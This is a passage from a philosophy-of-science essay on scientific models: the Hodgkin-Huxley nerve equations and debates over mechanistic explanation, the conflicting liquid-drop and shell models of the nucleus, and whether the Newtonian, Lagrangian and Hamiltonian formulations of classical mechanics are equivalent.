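They chose the fourth power to match the shape of their recordings. *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels* recounts that the potassium current rose after a delay but fell immediately, and faster than it rose. The fourth power of n behaves the same way. If n rises from 0 towards 1 with time constant τ, it reaches 0.18 after a fifth of τ, when n⁴ is only 0.001. If n decays from 1, it falls to 0.37 after τ, when n⁴ is already down to 0.02.

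Hodgkin and Huxley suggested that the formula might have a physical basis, with potassium able to cross the membrane only where four similar particles have all moved into position. If each particle is in position with probability n, independently of the others, the probability that all four are is n⁴. But they did not rely heavily on this interpretation. A fifth or sixth power would have fitted somewhat better, and they kept the fourth because it was simpler. For sodium they used m³h, where h falls as the voltage rises and so shuts the current off. They warned that equations of a very different form could probably have fitted the data equally well.

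### Craver's case that the model was a sketch

In *When mechanistic models explain*, the philosopher of neuroscience Carl Craver takes this warning literally. He compares the equations to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicts where the planets will appear without explaining why they move. He quotes the neuroscientist Michael Mauk, who observed that Hodgkin and Huxley could have replaced their formulas for the conductances with look-up tables of measured values. The predictions would have been the same, but nobody would think the tables explain the conductances.

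Craver holds that a model explains when it describes a mechanism, meaning the parts of a system, what they do and how they are organised. He calls a description with gaps a mechanism sketch, and likens an ideally complete description to Railton's ideal text. In his view, Hodgkin and Huxley had a sketch because they could not say how the membrane changes its conductance. They admitted that the membrane's thickness and composition were unknown, and *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* points out that their papers never mention ion channels, which are proteins with a pore that opens or closes as the voltage changes. Craver argues that no one explained the impulse until later researchers worked out how the channels do this.

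The historical evidence is more mixed than Craver suggests. Levy, in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, notes that Hodgkin and Huxley wrote in the sentence after their warning that simple changes in permeability are "a sufficient explanation" of the phenomena they had fitted. They seem to have thought that they had explained the impulse by changes in permeability, but had not explained those changes. Craver's own view is close to this, since he allows that the equations, together with the circuit and what physiologists already knew about ions, were a partial explanation.

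Craver also has an argument that does not depend on what the two physiologists thought. He argues that an explanation should let people say what would happen if things were different, and that knowing the mechanism lets them answer more such questions. His examples include a fibre of another diameter, a membrane with more channels, and less sodium outside the cell. But the 1952 equations can handle all of these. The radius of the fibre enters the calculation of speed, more channels would mean a higher maximum conductance, and removing sodium from the surrounding fluid lowers V_Na. The equations are less help with his example of tetrodotoxin, the pufferfish poison, which blocks sodium channels. Setting the sodium conductance to zero makes the calculated impulse disappear, but no one could learn from the equations that the membrane has pores or that a molecule could plug them.

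David Kaplan and Craver later turned the idea into a general requirement in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011). They hold that a model explains only if its variables plausibly correspond to parts of the mechanism or their properties, and the mathematical dependencies between variables plausibly correspond to causal ones. Philosophers call this the model-to-mechanism mapping requirement, or 3M. In 1952 the voltage and the ionic currents met it, but n did not correspond to anything physiologists could identify.

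The fourth power in Hodgkin and Huxley's formula for potassium conductance, 36n⁴, now corresponds roughly to the structure of the potassium channel. The channel has four subunits, which change shape when it opens, though they twist rather than cross the membrane as Hodgkin and Huxley's particles were supposed to. Craver calls the match fortuitous, which seems fair because Hodgkin and Huxley might have chosen a fifth power. On the 3M view, the formula has become more explanatory since 1952 although it has not changed.

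### Levy's reply: adding up the channels

Arnon Levy thinks Craver has misidentified what the model was for. Levy agrees that Hodgkin and Huxley had no firm account of how a single channel opens, but he thinks the model was meant to explain how the opening and closing of many channels produces a spike in a whole fibre. That explanation requires only what Levy calls the discrete gating picture. Each channel is either open or shut, lets through one kind of ion, and opens with a probability that depends on the voltage and not on neighbouring channels. The membrane's conductance is the sum of the conductances of its open channels.

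Some arithmetic shows why this is enough. Suppose a patch of membrane has a million potassium channels, each open with probability 0.316, the value of n⁴ in the second row of the table. On average 316,000 are open, and that number typically varies by chance by only about 465, or 0.15%. So although each channel opens and closes at random, the conductance of the patch is almost perfectly smooth. This result doesn't depend on what the channels are made of or how they open, much as the pressure of a thin gas hardly depends on which gas it is.

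Levy therefore distinguishes a sketch, which has gaps that scientists would fill if they could, from an abstraction, which leaves out details that the question doesn't require and that could make the answer harder to see. He counts Hodgkin and Huxley's model as an abstraction, even though they did not know the details it omits.

The 1952 equations don't by themselves support Levy's reading, because they don't specify that channels are either open or shut. They would work equally well if the whole membrane became gradually more permeable, and Levy admits that Hodgkin and Huxley never set out the gating picture explicitly. He finds it implicit in their reasoning and cites two of their results in its favour, though neither rules out every alternative. Hodgkin and Huxley failed to detect the electrical signature expected if a carrier molecule moved ions across the membrane. They also found that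 warming the axon changed how fast the conductance rose but not its maximum, as one would expect if warmth made the gates move faster without adding to their number.

Better evidence came around 1980, when Frederick Sigworth and Erwin Neher recorded currents from single sodium channels. The currents switched on and off in steps at random times, and several hundred of them added together resembled the smooth current of a whole cell. This supports Levy against Craver on an important point, because the recordings confirmed how the channels add up years before anyone knew a channel's detailed structure. *Acoustic neuromodulation from a basic science prospective* dates the first crystallised potassium channel to 1998. But the recordings also suggest that the explanation Levy credits to Hodgkin and Huxley was only a well-motivated guess in 1952.

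### Relevant details and complete explanations

Craver denies that adding detail always improves an explanation, though critics have read him that way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he points out that even in 2006 he described ideally complete explanations as unwieldy. Craver and Kaplan later argued that adding details makes an explanation better when the details are relevant. On their account, a complete explanation contains all the factors relevant to what someone wants explained and no others.

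They decide what is relevant by stating what needs explaining as a contrast. If the question is why a squid axon fired rather than staying at rest, the exact chemical make-up of its sodium channels may be irrelevant, since slightly different channels would also have produced an impulse. If the question is why tetrodotoxin stops impulses in a human nerve but not in a pufferfish's, a small difference in the channel protein is the main part of the answer.

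Krickel and Kohár, in *Beate Krickel and Matej Kohár on the Completeness of Mechanistic Explanation*, accept the approach but think it needs repair. They call one worry the "Vertical More Details are Better" objection. A channel matters to the impulse, the subunits matter to the channel, and the atoms matter to the subunits. If everything that makes a relevant part work is itself relevant, a complete account of the impulse would have to include a good deal of atomic physics. They believe mechanists can answer this objection, but the answer must include a stopping point that doesn't depend on what readers find convenient.

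Levy and the philosopher William Bechtel have argued that abstraction also matters for understanding how a mechanism is organised. They discuss patterns that recur in the networks through which genes regulate one another. In one pattern, protein X switches on the gene for protein Y, and a third gene, Z, needs both proteins to switch on. A short burst of X ends before enough Y has built up, so Z responds only to a lasting signal. A diagram of three letters and three arrows is enough to show this, and the same reasoning applies to many different proteins.

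Craver and Kaplan can accept the example, because the identity of the proteins makes no difference to whether Z ignores a short burst. The remaining disagreement is about details that do make a difference. Levy thinks leaving some of these out can improve an explanation by making a relation between levels visible. Craver and Kaplan count ease of use and generality as virtues of a model, but not explanatory ones. Sullivan and Khalifa treated the simplicity of the ideal gas derivation in the same way.

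### Models that explain why details do not matter

Robert Batterman and Collin Rice think the 3M requirement leaves out a kind of explanation. They discuss a model of a fluid in which identical particles hop around a grid of hexagons and bounce off one another by a few simple rules. No real fluid is like this, but on a large scale the particles reproduce the way a fluid flows through a pipe, fastest in the middle and slowest at the walls. Physicists can show that a wide range of systems with very different small-scale details share this large-scale behaviour, and they call such a range a universality class. On Batterman and Rice's view, the grid model explains the flow of water because it belongs to the same class as water. The explanation comes from showing that the other details are irrelevant, not from matching parts of the model to parts of the fluid.

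A mechanist could reply that the grid and the water share something that matters, since both conserve the number of particles and their momentum. Batterman and Rice don't deny this. They say that listing the shared features doesn't explain why those features are enough, and that showing that the other details are irrelevant does. This seems right, although it may only show that the two explanations answer different questions. The mechanist's explains why this water flows as it does, and theirs explains why such different fluids flow alike.

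Lauren Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, applies their account to nerve cells. Some cells can fire as slowly as one likes if the input is weak enough, and they do this with different combinations of channels. Mathematicians have shown that, near the threshold for firing, detailed models of these cells all reduce to one short equation,

dθ/dt = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ)I

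θ is the cell's position in its firing cycle, and I is now the input above threshold. For steady positive input, the equation gives a firing rate proportional to √I, so cutting the input to a quarter halves the rate. No term in the equation represents a channel, so it is hard to see how it could satisfy 3M. But it still explains why cells with different channels behave alike.

In *Minimal models and canonical neural computations* (2014), Mazviita Chirimuuta makes a similar case about computations that neuroscientists find repeatedly in the brain. One is divisive normalisation, in which a cell's response is its own input divided by the sum of a constant and the total input to its neighbours. With an input of 10, neighbours totalling 30 and a constant of 10, the response is 10/40, or 0.25. If a brighter scene doubles all the inputs, the response rises only to 20/70, or 0.29. The response therefore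 depends mainly on how the cell's input compares with its neighbours' input, and much less on overall brightness.

Different brain areas, and different animals, appear to carry out this operation with different cellular mechanisms. Chirimuuta concludes that describing the mechanism in one area would not explain why the operation is so common, and that the better explanation is that the operation encodes information efficiently. Her later book, *The Brain Abstracted* (2024), is more cautious about simplification. She argues that neuroscientists cannot avoid simplifying, but are liable to mistake the simplicity of their models for simplicity in the brain.

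Rice's *Factive Scientific Understanding Without Accurate Representation* (2016) goes further than his work with Batterman. Strevens allows a model to misstate only factors that make no difference, but Rice argues that a model can also misrepresent the difference-makers and still give understanding whose content is mostly true. He discusses honeybees, which often fly home from a patch of flowers before filling their crops, the stomachs in which they carry nectar. The more nectar a bee carries, the more energy it burns in flight. Paul Schmid-Hempel and colleagues compared a model in which natural selection favours the most energy gained per minute with one in which it favours the most energy gained per unit spent. The bees' behaviour fitted the second. Both models describe selection in an infinite population whose members pass on their traits perfectly, and no real population is like this.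 Biologists still learned that efficiency explains why the bees return with half-empty crops.

They could trust this result partly because other work had shown that, once a population is large enough, its size doesn't affect where selection ends up. As with the ideal gas, the justification for the false assumption came from outside the model.

Rice's other example, the Hawk-Dove game, isn't meant to describe any actual population. Two animals compete for something worth V. Hawks fight until one is injured and loses C. Doves back down from hawks and share with each other. If V is 4 and C is 10, a hawk gets −3 on average against another hawk and 4 against a dove, while a dove gets 0 against a hawk and 2 against a dove. When hawks make up 40% of the population, both types average 1.2, so neither becomes more common. John Maynard Smith and George Price used games of this kind to show that animals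 could evolve to hold back in fights without any benefit to the group playing a part. Rice counts this as understanding because it is true that such evolution is possible, and biologists can fit that truth into what else they know.

Craver would call the game a "how-possibly" model and deny that it explains anything. The same label applies to Hodgkin and Huxley's four particles. By Rice's standard, the particles did give some understanding in 1952, because they showed how units that respond independently to voltage could produce a delayed rise and a fast fall. They gave no reason to think that the membrane contained four components of any kind.

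### When an omitted detail starts to matter

A detail that is irrelevant to one question can be essential to another, and readers usually can't tell from a model which questions it was built for. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations suit the squid axon, which jumps straight to a fairly high firing rate once the input passes its threshold. Some neurons in snails and slugs can fire slowly, without this jump. To model them, John Connor and Charles Stevens had to add a potassium current that the squid equations leave out. The omission was easy to repair because they could keep the rest of the framework.

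Averaging over channels also works only when there are many of them. In a patch with 100 potassium channels rather than a million, the chance variation in the example above is about 15% of the conductance. In a very thin fibre, impulses can start or fail by chance, but the 1952 equations always give the same output for the same input. To model these chance events, a modeller has to put the individual channels back in.

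Other omissions are harder to repair because the equations have no place for what is missing. *Thinking About the Nerve Impulse* points out that the model treats the impulse as purely electrical, and questions the common habit of treating the model as complete. Physiologists have also measured a slight swelling of the fibre as an impulse passes, and a release of heat followed by its reabsorption. These effects hardly matter for calculating the voltage, but they may matter a great deal for explaining how ultrasound can stimulate a nerve, because the circuit has no term for pressure. Craver and Kaplan can rightly say that the new question makes more details relevant, but researchers often find out that a detail is relevant only after a model without it has failed.

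### A complete list that explains nothing

The full list of a neural network's weights leaves nothing out, but Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that it gives no understanding of how the network tells a cat from a dog. They think understanding requires a compact description. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go at the level of the best programs. A network that recognises objects has to store many facts about the world that don't follow from any principle, such as that balloons are often red and held by children. At the time, researchers had compressed networks for a standard image-recognition task to about 100,000 adjustable numbers, which is still far too many for anyone to follow.

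Lillicrap and Kording recommend studying how networks learn, since the training code takes up fewer than a hundred lines. This helps to explain how a network came to have its weights, but not what those weights do when the network processes a picture of a cat.

They also consider whether a few large-scale quantities could stand in for millions of small ones in a network, as they do in a gas. They doubt it, because gas atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, while each cell in a brain may be unique and shaped by everything the animal has learned. By the same reasoning, Levy can add up potassium channels because they all do the same job independently, but the neurons in a trained network do different jobs and depend on one another.

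This applies to some networks more than others. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes a simulated network of 5,000 neurons whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions, so six numbers are enough to track it. That network is linear, and much simpler than one that recognises images. But Lillicrap and Kording's argument is also about describing everything a network can do, and a short description of one behaviour might exist even if there is no short description of them all.

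Such a description has the same weakness as the squid equations. In the small network with two switches, neuron B matters only when both are on. Someone who had tried the network only with one switch on, or neither, could leave B out and say that the output is the sum of the inputs. This description is short and accurate for every case they had tried, but with both switches on it gives 2, while the network gives 0. Unlike Hodgkin and Huxley, they could find what they had left out in the full list of weights, if they had a reason to look.

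## The atomic nucleus: models that contradict one another

Most of the argument about the nerve impulse concerns what a model may leave out, but two standard models of the atomic nucleus contradict each other about the same particles. In the liquid-drop model, the protons and neutrons in a nucleus, called nucleons, interact strongly with their neighbours, like molecules in a drop of water. In the shell model, nucleons move almost independently through a shared potential. A textbook chapter, *Nuclear Models*, explains that physicists invented such models because they could not solve the equation for many interacting nucleons, and that each model explains only part of the data.

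### The binding energy of a drop

In 1935 the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker turned the liquid-drop idea into a formula for binding energy, the energy needed to pull a nucleus apart into separate nucleons. For a nucleus with Z protons and A nucleons in all, one common version gives the binding energy in millions of electronvolts (MeV) as

B = 15.75A − 17.8A^(2/3) − 0.711Z²/A^(1/3) − 23.7(A − 2Z)²/A + 11.18/√A

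The first term grows with the number of nucleons because the nuclear force has a short range, so each nucleon attracts only those near it. The second term is subtracted because nucleons at the surface have fewer neighbours. The third accounts for the electrical repulsion between protons. The fourth lowers the binding energy when the numbers of protons and neutrons differ, and the last reflects the tendency of nucleons to pair up. The last term has the sign shown when the numbers of protons and neutrons are both even, as they are in all the examples below.

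For lead-208, which has 82 protons and 126 neutrons, the terms come to 3,276 − 625 − 807 − 221 + 1, or 1,624 MeV. The measured value is 1,636 MeV.

| Nucleus | Protons | Neutrons | Formula (MeV) | Measured (MeV) | Difference (MeV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tin-132 | 50 | 82 | 1,086 | 1,103 | −17 |
| Dysprosium-164 | 66 | 98 | 1,337 | 1,338 | −1 |
| Lead-208 | 82 | 126 | 1,624 | 1,636 | −12 |
| Uranium-238 | 92 | 146 | 1,804 | 1,802 | +2 |

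An error of 12 MeV in lead is less than 1% of its binding energy, and the size of the error depends on the version of the formula. Some textbooks replace Z² with Z(Z − 1) because a proton doesn't repel itself. With the same coefficients, this reduces the shortfall in lead to 2 MeV, but the formula then overestimates uranium by 13 MeV. Lead is still about 15 MeV more tightly bound relative to uranium than the formula implies.

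The evidence is clearer just beyond lead-208. Removing two neutrons takes 14.1 MeV from lead-208 but only 9.1 MeV from lead-210, whereas the formula gives 12.4 and 11.9 MeV. A smooth formula of this kind can't produce such a sudden fall, whatever its coefficients.

The formula is also only partly a model of a liquid, despite its name. Its fourth term comes from the Pauli exclusion principle, which forbids two identical nucleons from occupying the same quantum state, so surplus neutrons must occupy higher-energy states. The usual derivation of this term treats the nucleons as particles that don't interact, and gives only about half the measured coefficient.

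### Shells and magic numbers

Nuclei with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 or 126 protons or neutrons are unusually stable, and physicists call these numbers magic. Lead-208 and tin-132 are doubly magic because they have magic numbers of both protons and neutrons.

The shell model explains the magic numbers by counting states. The simplest bowl-shaped potential has energy levels in groups, or shells, that hold 2, 6, 12, 20, 30 and 42 protons, and the same numbers of neutrons. The shells are therefore full at running totals of 2, 8, 20, 40, 70 and 112. Only the first three totals match the observed magic numbers.

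In 1949 Maria Goeppert Mayer and a group that included Hans Jensen independently found the missing effect. A nucleon has lower energy when its spin points the same way as its orbital motion. In the larger shells, this effect is strong enough to pull one group of states down towards the shell below. The group from the fourth shell holds 8 nucleons and forms a small shell of its own, which brings the total from 20 to 28. The groups from the next three shells hold 10, 12 and 14 nucleons and join the shells below them, which brings the totals from 40 to 50, from 70 to 82 and from 112 to 126.

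In the shell model, any neutron after the 126th has to go into a higher-energy shell, so it is easier to remove. The model also predicts that the odd neutron in lead-209 gives the nucleus a spin of 9/2, which experiments confirm. The liquid-drop formula gives no value for the spin.

### What each model gets right

The drop model works best for fission. If uranium-238 splits into two equal halves, the formula predicts that their larger total surface raises the energy by 178 MeV, while the greater distance between protons lowers it by 359 MeV. The split should therefore release about 181 MeV. Real fission releases roughly 200 MeV once later radioactive decays are included.

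The simple liquid-drop model predicts that nuclei will tend to split evenly, but uranium usually doesn't. The larger fragment tends to be close in size to tin-132, because closed shells make such fragments especially stable. The drop formula is also inaccurate for very small nuclei. It gives a binding energy of 22 MeV for helium-4, which has 2 protons and 2 neutrons, but the measured value is 28.3 MeV.

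The simple shell model, which treats nucleons as moving independently in a spherical potential, has the opposite weaknesses. It works well near magic numbers but poorly between them, where many nuclei are shaped more like a rugby ball. Some of these nuclei emit certain gamma rays over a hundred times faster than they could if a single nucleon were changing its level, which suggests that many nucleons move together. The simple model also cannot describe how a nucleus stretches and divides.

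So the two models are not equally accurate, and a physicist can often tell which one to use, but they still contradict each other. Taken literally, they imply that the nucleons in the same piece of lead both collide constantly, as particles in an ordinary liquid do, and cross the nucleus without colliding, as they must to have anything like an orbit.

### Morrison's objection to perspectivism

Ronald Giere thought scientists could accept many models of one system because each is a perspective on it. In his view, as described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science*, models are selective, as scanners are. A CAT scan detects X-rays and shows the brain's structure, while a PET scan detects gamma rays and shows its activity. Neither shows the brain independently of any perspective. Giere preferred to say that a model is similar to its target in certain respects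 and for certain purposes, rather than that it is true.

Margaret Morrison argued that this doesn't help with the nucleus. She accepted that many models that seem to conflict are complementary, like the two brain scans, since a brain can have both the structure and the activity they show. But the drop and shell models contradict each other about how nucleons move, however selective each model is. Massimi (2018), in *Perspectival modeling*, reports Morrison's conclusion that perspectivism collapses into a sophisticated instrumentalism, the view that models are tools for calculation. The claim "from the liquid-drop perspective, the nucleus is a fluid" contradicts the shell model if it means that the nucleus is a fluid. If it means only that treating the nucleus as a fluid gives good answers for fission, an instrumentalist would agree.

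Massimi, who also defends a form of perspectivism, shares some of Morrison's worries about Giere's version. She points out that the contradiction depends on reading each model as an attempt to describe essential properties that the nucleus actually has. Scientists use some models instead to explore what might exist. Her example is the search for new particles at CERN, where physicists use many incompatible models to work out which possibilities their data exclude, and can make progress this way without believing any of the models.

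This account suits the present less well than the 1930s, when physicists had little idea what held a nucleus together. Massimi distinguishes her exploratory models from models of phenomena that scientists already know to exist. Physicists who calculate the binding energy of lead-208 already know that it exists, so they aren't asking whether such a nucleus is possible. According to *Perspectival Realism by Michela Massimi* (2023), a review of her later book, she also emphasises that several communities of researchers contributed to the knowledge behind the shell model. That explains how physicists reached the model, but not what they should believe about the drop.

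### Dispositions and processes

Anjan Chakravartty's *Perspectivism, inconsistent models, and contrastive explanation* (2010) offers a more realist response to inconsistent models. Its example is salt, which dissolves in fresh water but not in water that is already saturated. Nobody concludes that salt has contradictory properties, because it has a disposition to dissolve that it shows only in some circumstances. Chakravartty thinks scientists learn the same kind of fact from inconsistent models. Water behaves like a continuous medium when it flows round a stone and like separate particles when a dye spreads through it, and both facts are true from every perspective.

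Chakravartty doesn't discuss the nucleus, but his account extends to it easily. Uranium is disposed to stretch and split when it absorbs a neutron. Lead-209 is disposed to lose its last neutron with little energy input. Anyone can accept both statements without contradiction.

The account is less helpful when both models apply in the same circumstances. Lead-208 has a single binding energy, and both models apply to it. The drop formula gives the smooth part and misses some of the rest, which closed shells explain. We don't have to do different things to the nucleus to bring out each part. Chakravartty could reply that lead has one disposition to resist being pulled apart, and that each model captures something about its strength. But that would no longer explain why models with contradictory assumptions both contribute to the answer.

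He distinguishes facts about dispositions from the underlying facts about constitution. Chemists can explain why salt dissolves in some conditions by citing the forces between its ions and water molecules, but he does not require such an explanation, because people can know what salt does without it. This distinction protects scientific knowledge from Morrison's objection, although someone who wants to understand the nucleus will probably still ask how the nucleons move.

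*Models of the Nucleus* accepts that the drop and shell models contradict each other about what a nucleus contains, but argues that they are compatible about processes and that experiments support conclusions only about processes. On this view, a physicist may conclude from fission experiments that the nucleus stretches and divides, but not that it is a fluid. The distinction seems right for fission, but it is harder to apply to the models' main conflict, because whether a nucleon crosses the nucleus without a collision is a question about a process.

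### Combining the models

Sandra Mitchell developed her integrative pluralism for biology. In *Why integrative pluralism?*, she argues that a model of a single cause, such as genetic variation, gives a valuable but partial account of a complex system. Biologists need many such models and have to combine them to explain any particular case. In later work on protein folding, she describes physical, chemical and biological models that add to and correct one another. Deulofeu and Suárez (2023) doubt that integration is always achievable. Mitchell claims that compatible models can be integrated, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the nucleus as an open problem for her view.

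Nuclear physicists combined the two models, but they had to change them first. In the early 1950s James Rainwater, Aage Bohr and Ben Mottelson developed the collective model, in which nucleons still move almost independently, but the shared potential can stretch, vibrate and rotate. When such a nucleus rotates, its energies are proportional to J(J + 1), where J is the amount of rotation and takes the values 2, 4, 6 and so on. The lowest rotational state of uranium-238 is at 45 thousand electronvolts (keV), so the next two should be at 150 and 314 keV, and experimenters find them at 148 and 307 keV.

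In the 1960s Vilen Strutinsky combined the models in another way. He took the smooth energy of a stretched nucleus from the drop model and added a correction for how its shells fill. The combination explained why some heavy nuclei must pass two energy barriers before they split, whereas the drop model alone gives only one. This looks like what Mitchell recommends, since each model supplies part of the explanation of one event.

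Neither combination requires anyone to believe that nucleons jostle like water molecules. Physicists could also explain by then how strongly interacting particles could move almost freely. When two nucleons collide, each has to end up in a state that no other identical nucleon occupies. In a nucleus at low energy, nearly all the states within reach are full, so most collisions can't happen. The strong forces that hold the drop together are therefore compatible with the independent motion in the shell model. Inferring frequent collisions from strong forces would be reasonable for water, but it is a mistake for such a nucleus. On Potochnik's broad definition, treating the nucleus as a fluid is then just an idealisation.

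This weakens Morrison's case, though it doesn't show that she was wrong about perspectivism. Physicists made the conflict less serious by learning more about nucleons and no longer asserting part of one model, without needing to treat truth as relative to a perspective.

### Calculating nuclei from the forces between nucleons

In 2011 Morrison took the conflict between nuclear models as a sign that physicists lacked a proper theoretical understanding of the nucleus. Physicists have since become much better at *ab initio* calculations, which start from the forces between nucleons instead of an assumed drop or shell. Hu (2026), in *Ab Initio Nuclear Theory for Heavy Nuclei*, dates the first accurate calculation of lead-208 to 2022.

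Bonaiti, Hagen and Papenbrock (2025), in *Structure of the doubly magic nuclei 208Pb and 266Pb*, used forces with constants fitted only to data on systems of at most four nucleons. They began with nucleons moving independently in a shared potential, as in the shell model, and added corrections for how the nucleons affect one another. This gave a binding energy of 1,630 MeV for lead-208. The close match with experiment is partly luck, because enlarging the calculation changed the result by about 20 MeV, and they estimate that further corrections would make it about 2% too high. The drop formula, with five fitted numbers, has a smaller error than that for lead.

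The calculation is more impressive for excited states. In the lowest excited state of lead-208, the whole nucleus vibrates, as a drop would. In another, a single neutron jumps to a higher shell. Bonaiti and colleagues calculated both states from the same forces, and the energies agreed well with experiment. So one nucleus can, without contradiction, behave collectively in one state and like a set of independent particles in another.

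Their results also help to explain why the shell model works. They estimate that corrections to independent motion supply several hundred MeV of lead's binding energy, so the nucleons' motions are far from independent. Yet in most of the states they calculated for lead-209, the description "lead-208 plus one extra neutron" accounts for about 90% of the quantum state. For one state it accounts for only 70%, so the simple picture is less reliable there, which a physicist could not have learned from the shell model alone.

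Physicists still need the partial models to interpret the output. A computer can produce the energies of two states, but physicists use the older models to describe one as a vibration and the other as a neutron changing shells. The calculations also have limits. Lead-208 is comparatively easy to calculate because it is round. Hu reports that *ab initio* methods have reproduced the rotation of stretched nuclei only up to about 80 nucleons, and that strongly deformed nuclei remain a significant challenge. Uranium-238, the best case for both the drop and the collective model, is well beyond that size.

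Even a perfect calculation would not fully settle how independent the nucleons are. Bonaiti and colleagues used a version of the nuclear force that physicists had smoothed mathematically to make the calculation manageable. In principle, smoothing leaves every measurable energy unchanged if physicists keep all the extra forces it generates. But it alters the quantum state and usually makes the nucleons look more independent. The 90% figure therefore depends partly on the chosen version of the force, and physicists could get a different figure without changing any prediction.

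## Classical and quantum mechanics: rival theories that predict the same results

Whole theories can differ and still predict the same measurements, as versions of the nuclear force can. Theories are empirically equivalent when they make the same predictions about everything observable, and theoretically equivalent when they also make the same claims about the world in different forms. Most physicists think the three standard versions of classical mechanics are equivalent in both senses. Bohmian mechanics and the many-worlds interpretation, two accounts of quantum physics, seem to be only empirically equivalent.

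### One spring, three methods

Suppose a half-kilogram mass sits on a frictionless table, attached to a spring with a stiffness, k, of 8 newtons per metre. Someone pulls the mass 10 cm from its resting place and lets go.

Newton's method starts from the force. A spring stretched by a distance x pulls back with a force of −kx, and force equals mass times acceleration, so

m d²x/dt² = −kx

The solution is x = A cos(ωt), where A is the initial stretch and ω = √(k/m), which is 4 radians per second here. The mass completes one oscillation every 2π/4 = 1.57 seconds. After 0.2 seconds it is 10 cos 0.8, or 7.0 cm, from its equilibrium position.

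Joseph-Louis Lagrange's method, from the 18th century, doesn't need the force. A physicist writes down the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, L = ½mv² − ½kx², known as the Lagrangian. The mass then moves so that

d/dt(∂L/∂v) = ∂L/∂x

Here ∂L/∂v is mv and ∂L/∂x is −kx, so Lagrange's equation reduces to Newton's again. The path that satisfies Lagrange's equation also makes the total of L over time stationary, meaning that a slight change of path leaves the total almost unchanged.

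William Rowan Hamilton's method, from the 1830s, uses the total energy, H = p²/2m + ½kx², where p is the momentum. It has two equations:

dx/dt = ∂H/∂p = p/m and dp/dt = −∂H/∂x = −kx

By the first equation, momentum is mass times velocity. Substituting this into the second gives Newton's equation once more.

| Time | Position | Force | L | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 cm | −0.80 N | −40 mJ | 40 mJ |
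| 0.20 s | 7.0 cm | −0.56 N | 1 mJ | 40 mJ |
| 0.39 s | 0 cm | 0 N | 40 mJ | 40 mJ |

The methods agree on the position at every moment, although each calculates it from a different quantity. *31 Lectures on Geometric Mechanics* (2024) proves that the three sets of equations are equivalent for any particles whose forces derive from a potential energy, such as the force of a spring. Friction does not derive from a potential energy, so on a rough table the L and H above give the wrong motion unless the physicist adds a separate term for it. Newton's method needs only an extra force.

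### Whether the three methods are one theory

*Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (2018) explains that philosophers often treat empirical equivalence as necessary for theoretical equivalence, but only some treat it as sufficient. In *Formulations of Classical Mechanics*, North (2019) reports that physics textbooks treat the Newtonian, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations as notational variants. On the textbook view, moving from Newton's equations to Hamilton's is like changing the coordinates on a sheet of graph paper, which gives the points new numbers but leaves the paper the same.

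North doubts this. In a Newtonian world, particles move because forces act on them, while in a Lagrangian or Hamiltonian world they move because of their energies. The methods also allow different coordinates. Newton's equation keeps its standard form only in straight-line coordinates, Lagrange's keeps its form in any coordinates for position, and Hamilton's even allows changes that mix positions with momenta. North suggests that a Newtonian world therefore has a fully Euclidean space, a Lagrangian world a looser geometry, and a Hamiltonian world only something like a measure of volume. She had already argued in *The "Structure" of Physics* (2009) that Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics are different theories. Other things being equal, she prefers the theory with the least structure, which is Hamilton's.

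In *Classical Mechanics Is Lagrangian; It Is Not Hamiltonian*, Curiel (2011) agrees that the theories differ but favours Lagrange's. He works through the spring by both methods and gets the same motion. In Lagrange's method, v has to be the rate at which the position changes, or a physicist could not set up the equation. In Hamilton's method, the relation between momentum and velocity depends on H. If H were p, the position would change at a rate of 1 whatever the momentum. No classical object behaves like that, so physicists using Hamilton's method have to add an assumption that excludes such cases. Curiel concludes that the same line of algebra is a precondition in Lagrange's theory but a prediction in Hamilton's.

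*Quantum mechanics in configuration space in context* (2026) also denies full equivalence, but it favours Newton's version as the most direct description of particles. So people who agree that the three methods describe different worlds disagree about which method to prefer, and each of the three has supporters. One of these views may be right, but there is evidently no agreed way to work out what world a set of equations describes.

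In *Equivalent and Inequivalent Formulations of Classical Mechanics*, Barrett asks what test the theories would have to pass to count as equivalent. The strictest test, model isomorphism, requires every model of one theory to have a counterpart in the other with the same mathematical structure. A model here is one possible system as the theory describes it, such as our spring. Barrett thinks North relies on something like this test, but he rejects it because it can fail theories that differ only by convention. For example, physicists can write general relativity with a minus sign on either the time part or the space part of the distance formula. The two versions fail the test, even though the choice of sign is only a convention.

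A second test, definitional equivalence, requires that the vocabulary of each theory can be defined in terms of the other's in a compatible way. Barrett finds this too strict as well, because it counts geometry based on points and geometry based on lines as inequivalent. He prefers categorical equivalence, which compares all the models of each theory, together with the maps between models that preserve whatever matters in that theory. The theories are equivalent if some translation carries the models and maps of each into those of the other and back without loss, and keeps the predictions the same.

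For the spring, we translate the Lagrangian description into a Hamiltonian one by defining the momentum p as ∂L/∂v and the Hamiltonian H as pv − L, where L is the Lagrangian. A similar procedure translates back. Barrett proves that the two theories are equivalent if Lagrangian mechanics is understood as the space of positions and velocities with its L, and Hamiltonian mechanics as the space of positions and momenta with its H. They are not equivalent if "Hamiltonian mechanics" means a more general version that need not separate positions from momenta.

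The standard translation also fails if all that matters is how the state changes over time. Doubling the spring's Lagrangian leaves the motion unchanged, because the Lagrangian appears on both sides of Lagrange's equation, but it doubles the momentum and energy that the translation produces. The translation therefore turns two equivalent Lagrangian descriptions into Hamiltonian descriptions that are not equivalent.

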